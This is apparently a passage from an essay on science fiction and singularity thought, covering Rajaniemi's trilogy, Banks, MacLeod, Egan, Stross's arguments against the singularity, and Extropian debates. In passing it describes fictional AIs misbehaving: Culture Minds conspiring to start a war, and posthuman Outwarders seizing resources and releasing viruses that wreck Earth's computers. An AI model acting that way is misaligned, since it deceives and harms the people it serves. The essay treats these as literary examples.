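| **You shoot** | You get 5, other gets 0 | 1 each |

Shooting scores higher whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player doesn't shoot, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player does. But two players who both shoot get 1 each when they could have had 3. Repeating the game can change this, because each player can punish the other's last move. In Locus' *Hannu Rajaniemi posthuman utopias* (2014), Rajaniemi said he got the idea from Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* and wondered about a prison that ran the game until criminals evolved into altruists. In his fictional prison, a prisoner who outscores his neighbours at the end of a round is copied into their cells, and the losers disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's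 Dilemma* describes similar evolutionary versions, in which high scorers reproduce faster.

Suppose a prisoner who always shoots is placed among others who play tit for tat, holding fire in the first game and then repeating the opponent's last move. Each pair plays *n* games in a round. The shooter scores 5 against each of his four neighbours in the first game and 1 in every later game, for a total of 4*n* + 16. Each neighbour scores 3 per game against each of three peaceful players and a total of *n* − 1 against the shooter, which adds up to 10*n* − 1. If nobody ever punished the shooter, he would score 5 in every game, for a total of 20*n*, and each neighbour would score 9*n*.

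| Games per round | Ordinary shooter | His neighbour | Unpunished shooter | His neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 20 | 9 |
| 2 | 24 | 19 | 40 | 18 |
| 3 | 28 | 29 | 60 | 27 |
| 10 | 56 | 99 | 200 | 90 |

With three or more games in a round, the ordinary shooter loses his cell, so the prison could breed cooperators as its wardens intend. The All-Defector, a rumoured flaw in the system, gets around this. It never cooperates and always looks like the person facing it. Le Flambeur meets what he takes for another copy of himself lounging beside a swimming pool. He points a finger at it instead of his gun, and it shoots him.

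Trusting a copy of oneself can be reasonable. Hofstadter asked twenty friends to choose once between cooperating and defecting, with that choice played against each of the others. He hoped they would reason that people who think alike will choose alike, and so all cooperate and collect $57 each. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. His reasoning works best for exact copies, who will make the same choice, and it fails when the other player only looks like a copy. In the prison, even genuine copies differ, because the wardens alter each prisoner slightly every time they revive him.

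The game also rewards prisoners who merely seem cooperative. Le Flambeur planned that day to make his opponent remember cooperation that never happened. After his escape he announces that he has become an altruist, but he drops the claim when his rescuer threatens to throw him out and fetch another copy.

By the end of the trilogy, the All-Defector intends to rewrite its universe's physical laws so that the universe expands as fast as possible and erases its rivals. Gwern recounts its reasoning that another universe may already be doing this, so it wants to act first, which amounts to defecting against every other universe. Mundy Reimer's 2020 review of *The Causal Angel* describes the All-Defector as a player that wins by simulating other minds perfectly, and le Flambeur finds a way to use those simulations against it.

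### What keeps copies loyal

A Founder with billions of copies has to know which are still loyal to him. Gwern observes that passwords are little use because anyone who copies a mind can extract its secrets. The Founders instead trust whoever wants what they want. Each has a Founder code, a memory of the experience that permanently fixed those wants. Chen remembers his father's assassination, which was broadcast live and left him determined to defeat death. Joséphine Pellegrini remembers her dying wish that her lover, le Flambeur, would return.

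But the codes are also information, so they can be stolen like passwords. In *The Fractal Prince*, le Flambeur steals the code of a Founder named Sumanguru and impersonates him, which shows that a mind can hold the right memory without the wish that is supposed to go with it.

Even a perfect test would only keep each clan loyal to itself. The Sobornost has one official goal, but each Founder also has a private one. Chen and Pellegrini want different things, and neither can change, because a Founder who changed would no longer pass as the same person. They therefore can't settle a quarrel by persuading each other, and by *The Causal Angel* (Rajaniemi, 2014) the Sobornost is in a civil war.

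Copies of one person may also disagree, depending on when they split off. In the last book, le Flambeur travels with a copy of Chen made at age four, before the assassination. The boy is reading C. S. Lewis's *The Last Battle* and objects that the characters can't all just die, so the older Chen's obsession may have begun before his Founder code. But the boy considers le Flambeur a friend, whereas the older Chen once took le Flambeur's brain apart neuron by neuron.

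For gogols who aren't Founders, the Sobornost uses the simpler method of editing them. Pellegrini put locks on le Flambeur's mind to keep him obedient. When the boy asks whether they are both dead, le Flambeur considers resetting him to a few days earlier to avoid answering, but decides not to because he knows what it's like to be an edited copy.

### The zoku

The Sobornost's great rivals, the zoku, began as teams of online gamers. They base their society on quantum states that nobody can copy. Suppose a machine could duplicate any quantum state, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so given an equal superposition of 0 and 1, the machine would produce a superposition of 00 and 11. Two independent copies would also include 01 and 10, so no machine can copy every state. Rajaniemi told Locus that he used this result to decide what a thief could steal in a world of plenty.

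The zoku's scarce resource is entanglement, a link between particles that makes measurements on them agree in ways classical physics can't explain. Entanglement can't carry messages, but it helps separated players coordinate. In one real game, each of two players receives a random 0 or 1 and must reply with a 0 or 1 without consulting the other. To win, their replies must match, unless both received a 1, in which case they must differ. Without entanglement, the best strategy wins 75 percent of the time, while players who share entangled particles can win about 85 percent. Gwern complains that readers who dismissed the zoku's technology as faster-than-light signalling missed the distinction between coordinating and sending messages.

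Members carry their entanglement in jewels and earn more by doing what their zoku wants. Reimer explains that entanglement gives their requests more weight, so members gain freedom by agreeing with the majority. The jewels also compel them to follow the group's collective will, or volition. Gwern thinks the jewels gradually turn each member into an extension of the zoku.

Le Flambeur takes advantage of this obedience. He needs to delay a ship on its way to Saturn, and a friend has already given him a jewel from the zoku that manages space traffic. He secretly causes a conflict between ships, solves it and collects a reward. Then he sets up a pyramid scheme among refugees and uses it to manipulate bids for routes. The zoku moves the ship to a slower route, as its rules require, giving him about another week. Some of the refugees' ships end up in a battle.

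A jewel also proves less than the zoku might hope. Although the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying the jewel, they allow the wearer's thoughts and memories to be copied if these are ordinary information, as most neuroscientists believe. The zoku know that a thief can also take the jewel, and they accept some theft because they care more about the group's survival than about any one member.

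### The Conjoiners and the Culture

Alastair Reynolds's Conjoiners, in the *Revelation Space* novels (from 2000), are people who share thoughts directly through brain implants but keep enough individuality to disagree. Nevil Clavain, one of their best soldiers, defects in *Redemption Ark* (2002) when he learns what their secret leadership is planning. Like the Core, the Conjoiners sell starship engines that nobody else can build or safely open. In the story "Weather" (2006), a crew discovers that each engine contains a living brain that controls the reaction. The brain belongs to a Conjoiner who agreed to the work, whereas the Core's travellers never knew they were working.

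People in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987–2012) depend on machines even more than the Hegemony does. Superhuman AIs called Minds run their ships and habitats and provide everything they need. The Minds don't always agree, and in *Excession* (1996) a group of them conspires to start a war. But they enjoy human company, and anyone can leave. *Look to Windward* (2000) gives a reason for their goodwill. Civilisations have tried to build perfect AIs free of their makers' culture, but these always abandon the physical universe at once. The Minds stay because they have some of their makers' values. People in the Culture can depend on them comfortably as long as those values last, but have no more power to enforce them than Gladstone had to control the Core.

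### Links to transhumanism

Simmons seems to have drawn on artificial life and theology. He acknowledged Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994), a book about self-organising machines, at the front of *The Rise of Endymion*. The book describes Ray's experiment and came out five years after *Hyperion*, so Simmons probably added the parasitic origin to a Core he had already invented. He also refers repeatedly to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Catholic priest who thought evolution was leading towards a single divine mind, which the Ultimate Intelligence resembles. Some transhumanists also admire Teilhard, but that doesn't show that Simmons had contact with them, and none of this evidence connects him with the Extropians.

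Rajaniemi's connections are much better documented. He told Locus that he was interested in "post-singularity, posthuman ideas" around the time he moved to Edinburgh. There he joined a writing group that included Stross, who thanked him for reading drafts of *Accelerando*. The ship that le Flambeur delays belongs to a zoku of system administrators and is called the *Bob Howard*, also the name of the computer expert in Stross's *Laundry Files*. The podcaster Danaylov (2014), in *Sci-Fi Author Hannu Rajaniemi on his Quantum Thief Trilogy*, calls him a fellow "SU" alumnus, presumably of Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil co-founded.

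Fedorov is a less reliable link. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* traces transhumanism to him and reports that many transhumanists consider him their founding saint. Gwern replies that hardly anyone in the West could read Fedorov before a translation of his main work in 1990, and that the founders of Western transhumanism show no trace of him. This is a strong argument against Fedorov as the origin, though transhumanists could still have adopted him later. Rajaniemi told Gwern that he learned about cosmism from blog posts in the mid-2000s and remembered discussing it with Stross. The idea had only recently reached his circle, so the Sobornost is not evidence that transhumanists had held it all along.

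Gwern and Reimer both find echoes of Yudkowsky in the trilogy, particularly of "coherent extrapolated volition", his 2004 proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The zoku's use of the word "volition" supports this reading, although a zoku enforces what its members want now, not what they would want if they were wiser. Rajaniemi (2024) praised Gwern's review for spotting "easter eggs I thought no one would ever find", but did not say which ones.

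## Satire and rejection of the singularity by hard SF writers

Rajaniemi borrowed ideas from the singularitarians but said little about the people themselves. Other hard SF writers mocked them or argued with them. The best-known joke is in *The Cassini Division* (1998), by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, a friend of Stross. A character in the book calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Christ will lift the faithful into heaven and leave everyone else behind. The joke implies that people who hope to upload themselves want the same thing from computers.

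### The Cassini Division

The character is Ellen May Ngwethu, the novel's narrator. In the online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), a reader recalled that Ngwethu is mocking the Outwarders, a faction of space settlers who became posthuman.

MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. Pawel Frelik, a critic writing in the Los Angeles Review of Books, names him as the first to use it, and Stross credited him in remarks that Canavan (2008) quotes. But in the 2012 discussion Stross said that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, though he couldn't remember where. Religious comparisons are older than the phrase. In *Escape Velocity* (1996), the critic Mark Dery wrote that people who wanted to leave their bodies behind held "a theology of the ejector seat".

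The novel criticises the Outwarders' conduct more than their predictions. According to the plot summary in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* (Hanson, 2000), some of the settlers wanted to help when Earth was in trouble, but the Outwarders cared only about conquering the universe. They seized resources, killed many of the other settlers and uploaded more as slaves. At Jupiter they took a moon apart, grew into minds as large as a million human ones and built a wormhole. Then they lost themselves in virtual reality and broadcast viruses that wrecked every electronic computer on Earth.

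Ellen's socialist society has to use mechanical computers, and its members believe that uploads are machines with no inner life. Ellen learns that this is false when she briefly becomes an upload herself. *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (Sullivan, 2005) points out to people who quote her joke that the Outwarders' predictions come true in the novel, since uploading worked and left them conscious. Anyone who repeats the joke as MacLeod's own verdict is relying on a character who was wrong about uploads and wanted to kill them.

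Ellen's side does kill all the minds on Jupiter, after viruses from somewhere on the planet take over visiting ships. By then the minds are saner descendants of the first ones, and they had earlier stopped the viruses when Earth asked. The viruses justify some of Ellen's fear but not her contempt. Her society lives by a doctrine called the true knowledge, which The Bactra Review's *The Cassini Division* summarises as the view that might makes right and nothing matters except what matters to you. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, loved the book and could not tell whether Ellen was humanity's saviour, its worst mass murderer or both.

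A reader asked Sullivan why such advanced beings would leave themselves open to so crude an attack. Sullivan suggested that the wormhole's builders had gone mad and that their descendants might have been short of resources. That would explain the humans' victory, but it would also mean that they met the posthumans at their weakest.

Hanson told the Extropians' email list that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" in the novel, and that their great crime was selfishness. He admitted the stereotype had some basis, since list members did strike outsiders as more selfish and less cultured than average. But he argued that selfish technical people would stay largely powerless, even if everything they predicted came true. Science fiction often lets a few people with a new technology decide the future, he wrote, but large organisations depend on coalitions of people with many different values.

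### Zendegi

In *Zendegi* (2010), Egan treats the believers less generously by making them wrong. Early in the book a stranger named Nate Caplan approaches Nasim Golestani, an Iranian scientist in the United States who is helping to map the brain's wiring. He tells her his IQ, offers her half a million dollars and asks to be the first person she uploads. He adds that she can reach him through his blog, Overpowering Falsehood. The name parodies Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, where Yudkowsky first published many of the essays that later became the core of LessWrong.

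The novel's Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project stands in for the Singularity Institute. Its members plan to set off an intelligence explosion that will create a godlike being within weeks or even hours. They persuade a rich man who hopes for immortality to leave them his fortune, then spend it without producing anything.

Egan mocks Caplan's vanity and the project's habit of raising money on a promise that nobody can check, but he gives no reason why the plan couldn't work. In the Blackford interview, he criticized people who thought such a takeoff overwhelmingly likely. The project's failure in the novel doesn't support that criticism, because Egan chose the outcome.

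His alternative to uploading is modest and does not involve copying a brain. Martin Seymour, an Australian journalist living in Iran, learns that he is dying and will leave behind a young son. Nasim, who now works for a company that runs a virtual-reality game, agrees to make a Proxy, a program that will spend time with the boy inside the game. Scanners record how Martin's brain responds to images and memories, and Nasim's team adjusts a generic model built from other people's brains until its responses match his. Martin tests the Proxy by playing the part of his son and provoking it. It loses its temper so badly that he gives up the plan. Nasim concludes that anyone who makes something human should make it whole.

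The plan is painful because it almost succeeds. The Proxy sounds like Martin and shares many of his reactions, but Martin can't tell from the tests it passes whether it has his self-control. It is also unclear what anyone would owe a program that had part of a father's mind and none of his freedom. Uploading in *Permutation City* avoids the first difficulty by copying everything, but nobody knew how to do that in 2010, and nobody does now.

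LessWrong users recognised themselves at once. A 2010 post titled "Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book" (SIAI was the Singularity Institute) quoted a review that found the satire too feeble to hurt its targets. Hanson's answer to MacLeod also applies to Caplan, because being vain about his IQ doesn't make him wrong about what computers will do.

### The Rapture of the Nerds

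Stross and the Canadian writer Cory Doctorow used the phrase as the title of a farce, *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012). A billion people remain on Earth, and the rest live as software in a cloud of computers made from dismantled planets. Huw Jones, a Welsh potter who hates technology, has to serve on a jury in Libya that decides which of the cloud's inventions people on Earth may use. He catches an infection that makes him a mouthpiece for an alien ambassador. He eventually ends up in the cloud, testifying before a galactic court that may exterminate everyone who still has a body.

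Frelik enjoyed the jokes but thought the book had little else to offer. He called it the literary equivalent of the *Transformers* films, because it bombards readers with wit as the films bombard viewers with special effects. Many of its targets come from the present, including corporate mergers, American politics and volunteer editors of online reference works. Other reviews were mixed, but Stross and Doctorow (2012) mentioned in the same online discussion that the hardcover was being reprinted within weeks.

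Neither writer meant the title purely as an insult. Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence" and said parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they excited its promoters. Stross said he would find it "kind of cool" if everyone uploaded into "AI heaven" tomorrow, and called himself a sceptic, "not a hater". Jon Lebkowsky, who took part in the discussion, saw the cloud in their book as essentially a human system, and therefore less bleak than some of the darkest possibilities.

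Uploading works in this novel, as it does in MacLeod's. A writer who wants villains or comedy from an idea usually has to let it come true in the story, so we can't infer from either book how likely its author thought uploading was. Stross had already given his opinion in an essay.

### Would anyone want a humanlike AI?

Readers of *Accelerando* kept writing to Stross assuming he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". In June 2011 he replied with an essay, reproduced on CodeProject as *Three arguments against the singularity*. He explained that he had taken part in the Extropians' discussions since the early 1990s but was neither an Extropian nor a libertarian. He couldn't prove that superintelligence, uploading or the simulation of whole worlds was impossible, but he thought the prospects were poor.

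Stross first argues that there would be little demand for a human-equivalent AI, which he expects to be a necessary step toward superintelligence. Human intelligence evolved to keep a particular kind of animal alive, and much of what came with it is useless in a machine. People sleep for about a third of their lives, can be lazy or unstable, and have plans of their own. Stross doesn't want a self-driving car that argues about the destination, and he expects companies that pay for machines to do work to leave such traits out.

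His second reason is ethical. If a program is conscious, switching it off may be murder, and evolving programs towards consciousness may be genocide. He thinks society might restrict such research as it restricts experiments on human embryos. Egan's regret about his evolved creatures in *Permutation City* comes from the same worry.

Stross also describes an AI design that he took from the novelist Karl Schroeder and used in his novel *Rule 34* (2011). People normally identify with their own bodies, but some patients with brain damage project their sense of self onto an outside object. An AI built to this design would identify with its user in a similar way and feel the user's needs as its own. Stross compares such a machine to the user's right hand and thinks it would be very unlikely to make itself superintelligent.

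The comparison with a hand is misleading, because a hand doesn't choose means to an end. An AI that cared only about its user would still have a reason to become more capable if that helped it meet the user's needs. Hanson makes a broader objection in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*. He writes that most thoughtful singularity fans would agree that designers will leave out human failings, but that we can infer little from this about when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve or what it will do to the economy. He thought Stross's essay was strong on emotion and "weak on argument". On the day it appeared, Hanson had published his own reasons for doubting that a self-improving AI would take off, and Stross recommended them to his readers.

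Ramez Naam, another science fiction writer, added an argument about growth in a guest post on Stross's blog in February 2014, the month in which SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) recommended it. In an updated version, Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of the improvement. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then make a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 41 percent. The next gain would be the square root of that factor, or about 19 percent. Multiplied together, all the later gains come to

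2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2,

so the process would stop at twice the intelligence of the first AI.

Under this formula, a designer exactly as intelligent as its own maker would improve on itself by a factor of √1, which is no improvement. Yet engineers have built better computers every few years, though they are hardly more intelligent than their parents. The formula includes only the latest gain in intelligence and leaves out the work that goes into the next design.

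Naam's example of the chipmaker Intel is better evidence. Intel uses tens of thousands of employees and probably millions of processor cores to design faster chips, which help to design the next ones, but the time between doublings has stayed roughly constant. But faster chips didn't make Intel's engineers think faster, whereas an AI that designs AI would benefit directly from each improvement.

Stross was largely right about what customers would want. In a passage that Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* highlighted in 2011, he predicted "increasingly solicitous machines" with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". The description fits the assistants that companies sell in 2026 well. Naam likewise expected people to want an AI secretary that followed complex instructions and had no wishes of its own.

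But both writers expected this preference to keep AI from taking off, and that prediction now looks wrong. oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026) collects essays from that month. One describes software engineers directing fleets of AI agents that write code. In another, the writer Alberto Romero says that OpenAI and Anthropic are betting on agents that can program better AI, which is close to what Egan's Bootstrap Project wanted to do. A company racing to build the best AI has an obvious use for an obedient AI researcher. Romero also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, doubts that this route leads to general intelligence, because language and code leave out too much of the physical world. His doubt about the method doesn't support Stross's prediction that nobody would want to try.

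The essay also becomes more confident as it goes on. Stross starts by saying he can't prove that a takeoff won't happen, and ends by saying that people won't see one of any kind, hard or slow. Nielsen wasn't writing about Stross in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, but his standard applies here. He thinks a reasonable sceptic could put the chance of human-level AI at 20 percent, but that putting it at 1 percent would require an understanding of human thought that nobody yet has.

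Stross hasn't changed his view on whether machines have minds. In an August 2026 post about his writing, quoted on oook.info, he says he sees "no reason to credit LLMs with sentience". He calls language models word-association mechanisms that have no bodies and can't connect their words with anything in the world. He argues that people still sense a mind behind any fluent text because natural selection favoured ancestors who saw intentions around them.

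He is right that fluent writing is poor evidence of experience, as the dispute over Rorschach in *Blindsight* also suggests. But these systems are no longer cut off from the world. Many accept photographs and sound as well as text, and a coding agent can run its program and correct it when it fails. A machine can therefore have many of the abilities that Stross's essay associated with a humanlike mind while the question of its consciousness remains open.

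### Uploads, souls and simulations

In his second argument, Stross considers uploading possible in principle but expects it to cause a religious conflict worse than the one over abortion. If a copied brain carries on as the same person, then the person was always a pattern in the brain, and believers must face the thought that their dead relatives are gone. He predicts "a holy war to end holy wars" before the technology spreads.

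Stross also quotes Moravec, the best-known advocate of uploading, who compared a human mind in a world of streamlined AIs to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. A mind that evolved in a body would need a simulated body and surroundings, and would waste much of its computing power on them. Stross thinks that even then, people's inborn love of nature would keep drawing them back to the real world or to perfect imitations of it.

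Religions have absorbed many discoveries that once seemed to threaten them, and a believer could say that the soul stays with the body or moves with the mind. A ban would also have to hold in every country able to do the work. On the body, Hanson agrees that unmodified uploads would probably lose out eventually, but replies that the important unknowns are whether uploads arrive before other powerful AI and how long they remain competitive. In his scenario, they could transform the economy before anything replaced them.

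The biggest obstacle to uploading so far has been technical. Naam, who is sure that uploading is possible, describes a simulation on an IBM supercomputer with 1.6 billion neurons, about as many as he says a cat's brain has. It ran about 600 times slower than real time. The best scanners that leave a brain intact can't distinguish groups smaller than about 10,000 neurons. An electron microscope can show single connections, but only if someone first cuts the brain into slices 30 nanometres thick, which kills the patient. Even a perfect wiring diagram might not be enough. The neurons in the IBM simulation had no receptors for drugs to act on, so Naam wonders whether an upload could take an antidepressant or get drunk.

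As of 2026, nobody has uploaded a person, so the holy war Stross described over uploading has had no cause to begin. He was right to doubt that uploading would come soon, though mostly for reasons other than the ones he stressed. Those doubts are no longer much of an argument against the singularity as a whole, because AI has advanced a long way without copying brains.

The third argument addresses the idea that we live in a simulation. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three statements is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to simulate their ancestors in detail, almost none that could do so want to, or people like us are almost certainly living in such a simulation. Stross suspects that anyone able to simulate their ancestors would have no interest in such primitive creatures. He adds that people inside a simulation could never disprove that they were in one.

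Hanson replies that a small fraction of a very large number may still be large. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If there were one day 10²¹ descendants, and only one in a billion of them simulated a single ancestor, there would be a trillion simulated people, ten for every real one. This weakens the claim about lack of interest but not Stross's point about testing, because a simulator could produce whatever evidence the inhabitants found. Nothing AI systems do in 2026 helps to show whether we live in a simulation. The answer hardly affects the forecast either, since superintelligence could appear in a simulated world as well as in a real one.

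Stross concludes that it would be unwise to live as if any of these things will arrive in his lifetime. This is sensible personal advice even for someone who gives them a fair chance. Governments, however, may need to prepare for events that probably won't happen. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, a guest post for Stross's blog, Schroeder (2011) recommends working out several scenarios and contrasts this with the "default future", the one that everybody assumes is coming. Both the singularity and its absence can become such a default.

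### The Torment Nexus

By 2023 Stross worried more about singularitarians' wealth than about whether they were deluded. That November he gave a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", according to *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023). The title comes from a 2021 joke by the writer and game designer Alex Blechman, in which an author invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a technology company proudly announces that it has built one. Willison (2023) quotes Stross as saying that today's technology billionaires read 1980s cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map".

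He gave examples the next month in an opinion article for Scientific American, where he urged technology billionaires to stop trying to make the stories of their youth real. Mark Zuckerberg spent $10 billion on a Metaverse, an idea from Neal Stephenson's satirical *Snow Crash*. Elon Musk wants to settle Mars, Jeff Bezos prefers giant orbiting habitats, and Peter Thiel pays for research on AI and longer life. Stross writes that novelists are entertainers who recycle earlier stories, much like a language model trained on the output of other language models, and he doubts that they deserve this attention.

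Only the Metaverse clearly fits the joke. Bezos's habitats come from hopeful plans of the 1970s. Musk names landing barges after ships in Banks's Culture novels, which depict a socialist utopia. Thiel told a journalist that he wanted to be immortal like Tolkien's elves. Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026) reports that Musk told Pentagon leaders in January 2026, "We want to make Star Trek real". These men mostly seem to be copying futures that their authors presented as attractive.

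Stross has another argument that suits these cases better. He says that even the cheerful science fiction of the last century contained bad assumptions, such as faith in technical solutions, contempt for the weak and the idea of space as a frontier to conquer. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*, takes seriously the idea that readers can mistake a warning for an invitation. His example is *Liar's Poker*, Michael Lewis's exposé of bond trading, which brought Lewis a flood of letters from people who wanted to become bond traders. But he complains that Stross moves from this argument to the very different one about assumptions. The two need different evidence. It is easy to see when a company has built something from a dystopia, but a critic who blames a novel's hidden assumptions has to show that the reader absorbed them from the novel and not from somewhere else.

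Stross also traces part of the billionaires' outlook to Fedorov and the Russian cosmists, whose influence he finds throughout science fiction. Gwern objects that hardly anyone in the West could read Fedorov before 1990, which makes the cosmists' influence on the magazines and paperbacks of the 1970s hard to accept.

His complaint exposes a weakness in what Hanson told the Extropians in 2000. By Stross's count, five readers of science fiction now control more than half a trillion dollars, so technical enthusiasts didn't stay powerless. Hanson could still answer that such men depend on customers, investors and employees who don't share their tastes. The Metaverse partly supports that answer, since Zuckerberg's money couldn't make people want it.

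Other writers had already worried about science fiction's effect on its readers. In 2004 the novelist Geoff Ryman and a group of students wrote the Mundane Manifesto, which asked writers to give up faster-than-light travel, visiting aliens and other conveniences that science makes unlikely. It warned that dreams of endless habitable worlds encourage people to waste the one they have. Stross complained in 2008 that the singularity, too, had become "magic pixie dust" that let writers do anything. The manifesto's test is harder to apply to AI than to starships, because no law limits a machine's intelligence as clearly as relativity limits a starship's speed.

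### The comparison with religion

The singularity resembles the Rapture in that both promise a sudden event, expected soon, that frees people from ageing bodies and death. oook.info quotes the management scholar Otto Scharmer, who sees even the resurrection of the dead in Kurzweil's plans to reconstruct lost people digitally. Scharmer draws on the philosopher Karl Löwith, who argued that the modern idea of progress is a secular version of the biblical story of the last days. The Space Review, reporting on a talk by Stross, found similar utopian hopes among people who want to settle space, and suggested that they and believers in the singularity may focus more on what they wish for than on what is likely.

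People who badly want to live forever may accept a weak argument that they soon can, so there is good reason to check singularitarians' evidence with extra care. Kevin Kelly, the author Simmons had acknowledged, remarked that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared AI forecasts with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no sign of this pattern. Many forecasters put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away whatever their age, which suggests a habit of guessing more than a fear of death.

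But a forecast isn't false just because people want it to come true. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years before the aeroplane was invented. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, LessWrong users discussed a paper that accused singularitarians of fideism, or belief on faith alone. One replied that if its authors had reasons to think the singularity improbable, they should "just give arguments against" it. This is right, and the same standard applies to singularitarians, who can't answer Stross by pointing out that he was tired of his fans. In a comment that a reader of Overcoming Bias quoted, Stross said he wasn't convinced that the singularity wouldn't happen, only "deathly tired of the cheerleader squad".

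The comparison with religion also leaves out people who expect the singularity and dread it. Their forecast offers no comfort, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation for it. But fear can distort judgement as much as hope does, and religions have frightening prophecies too.

A forecast becomes more like a prophecy when its supporters can redefine it to fit whatever happens. Vinge left little room for this, since he tied the word "singularity" to the arrival of superhuman minds and expected them by 2030. SelfAwarePatterns and Naam both noticed by 2014 that people were using the word for weaker things. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to an essay that oook.info quotes. He was probably using the word in a weaker sense too, since few people would be in a position to discuss Vinge's singularity calmly on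 a podcast once it had begun.

The same essay describes a more useful approach by the technology writers Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides. In December 2025 they listed events that would help distinguish an "economic singularity" from a powerful but ordinary technology. Signs of a singularity included job losses across many industries and new AI applications that destroyed famous companies. Signs of an ordinary technology included AI projects that stalled at the trial stage and investors who demanded profits that never came. Believers and sceptics can both check such a list.

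## How the Extropians, SL4 and LessWrong used the novels

Singularitarians discussed Egan's and Vinge's novels by email long before Egan satirised the movement in *Zendegi*. The archives contain some good evidence that the novels influenced them, and a lot of weak evidence. The best evidence is a person's own account of how a book changed their plans. If somebody argues from a novel's plot, the novel has at least affected how they think about the question. Borrowed words show only that people had read a book and expected others to recognise it, and a recommendation may mean only that somebody enjoyed the book.

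### The supply of dust

In the autumn of 1996 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, wrote to the Extropians list about a problem with *Permutation City*. Durham's universe is supposed to grow forever in the dust, without any particular computer running it. Sandberg pointed out that if spacetime can hold only a finite amount of information, the dust will run out and the city will stop growing.

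The Australian writer Damien Broderick sent this to Egan and posted the answer, with permission, in *Re: Upload rehearsal?* (Broderick, 1996). Egan thought the quantity of dust made no difference, because anyone who can link events in any order can also use the same event twice. The pattern 1001001110 therefore needs only one 1 and one 0. Our universe could be finite and Durham's endless, and both could be "different rearrangements of the same two pieces of dust". He suggested assuming, for economy, that there is only a single 0 and a single 1.

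The online essay *Dust* rejects the theory because of the same two marks, which Egan accepted as a consequence of it. Egan's answer keeps the city from running out of dust, but it gives the dust almost no role.

Sandberg checked whether the novel's world could work, much as Niven's readers had done with *Ringworld*. He took its metaphysics seriously enough to base calculations on it, but neither he nor Egan said in this exchange that the theory was true.

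### The 1998 debate

Two years later Hanson decided that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were on his list but did not contribute. The thirteen who did included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, the Extropian leader Max More and the science fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Broderick. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted a version credited to Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

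The subject was Vinge's nonfiction, but participants repeatedly mentioned his novels. Damien Sullivan, one of the thirteen, compared the Zones of Thought with the world economy. Civilisations in the High Beyond sell products that nobody lower down can make, even with full instructions, because local physics allows more complex organisation. Sullivan said that Western countries do the same because their laws and habits of trust allow more complex companies. He concluded that companies are already a kind of superintelligence and that the singularity had, in a sense, already happened. The comparison explains well why know-how is hard to transfer. It is less accurate about change, since South Korea became rich within a few decades, while no civilisation in the novel can escape the Slow Zone's limits through reform.

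Several contributors disputed Vinge's claim that people could not understand what came after the singularity. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, started from the common analogy that posthumans will be to people as people are to insects, and asked how well insects cope with us. An insect understands nothing, but its instincts amount to a model of the world, which can be judged by how well it works in its own terms. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is right often enough. Lice and cockroaches benefit greatly from living near people. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts.

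Finney was right that a crude model can be useful, but the insects we see are the ones that survived. The Rocky Mountain locust once swarmed across the American plains. It died out in the early twentieth century, probably because farmers ploughed and irrigated the valleys where it laid its eggs, a threat its instincts had no way of representing.

Sullivan went further and argued, much as Egan later did, that people can in principle understand anything a Power can. In *Singularity Analysis*, a long reply to the other commentators, Yudkowsky (1998) called this "flat wrong". A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so if a result required a machine with at least 10¹⁸ internal states, a person could carry out the steps on paper but could never hold the whole process in mind. This refutes the claim that simulating something is the same as understanding it, but it doesn't rule out a useful understanding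 of such processes, because people often understand large systems through summaries. For example, people can predict when a kettle will boil without tracking every molecule in it.

### Hanson asks for a mechanism

Hanson was more interested in how fast the transition would be. Vinge expected it to be very fast because machines would run simulations much faster than brains do. Hanson gave two reasons to doubt that progress depends on thinking speed in any simple way. Human progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years even though brains ran no faster, and computers had become far faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress.

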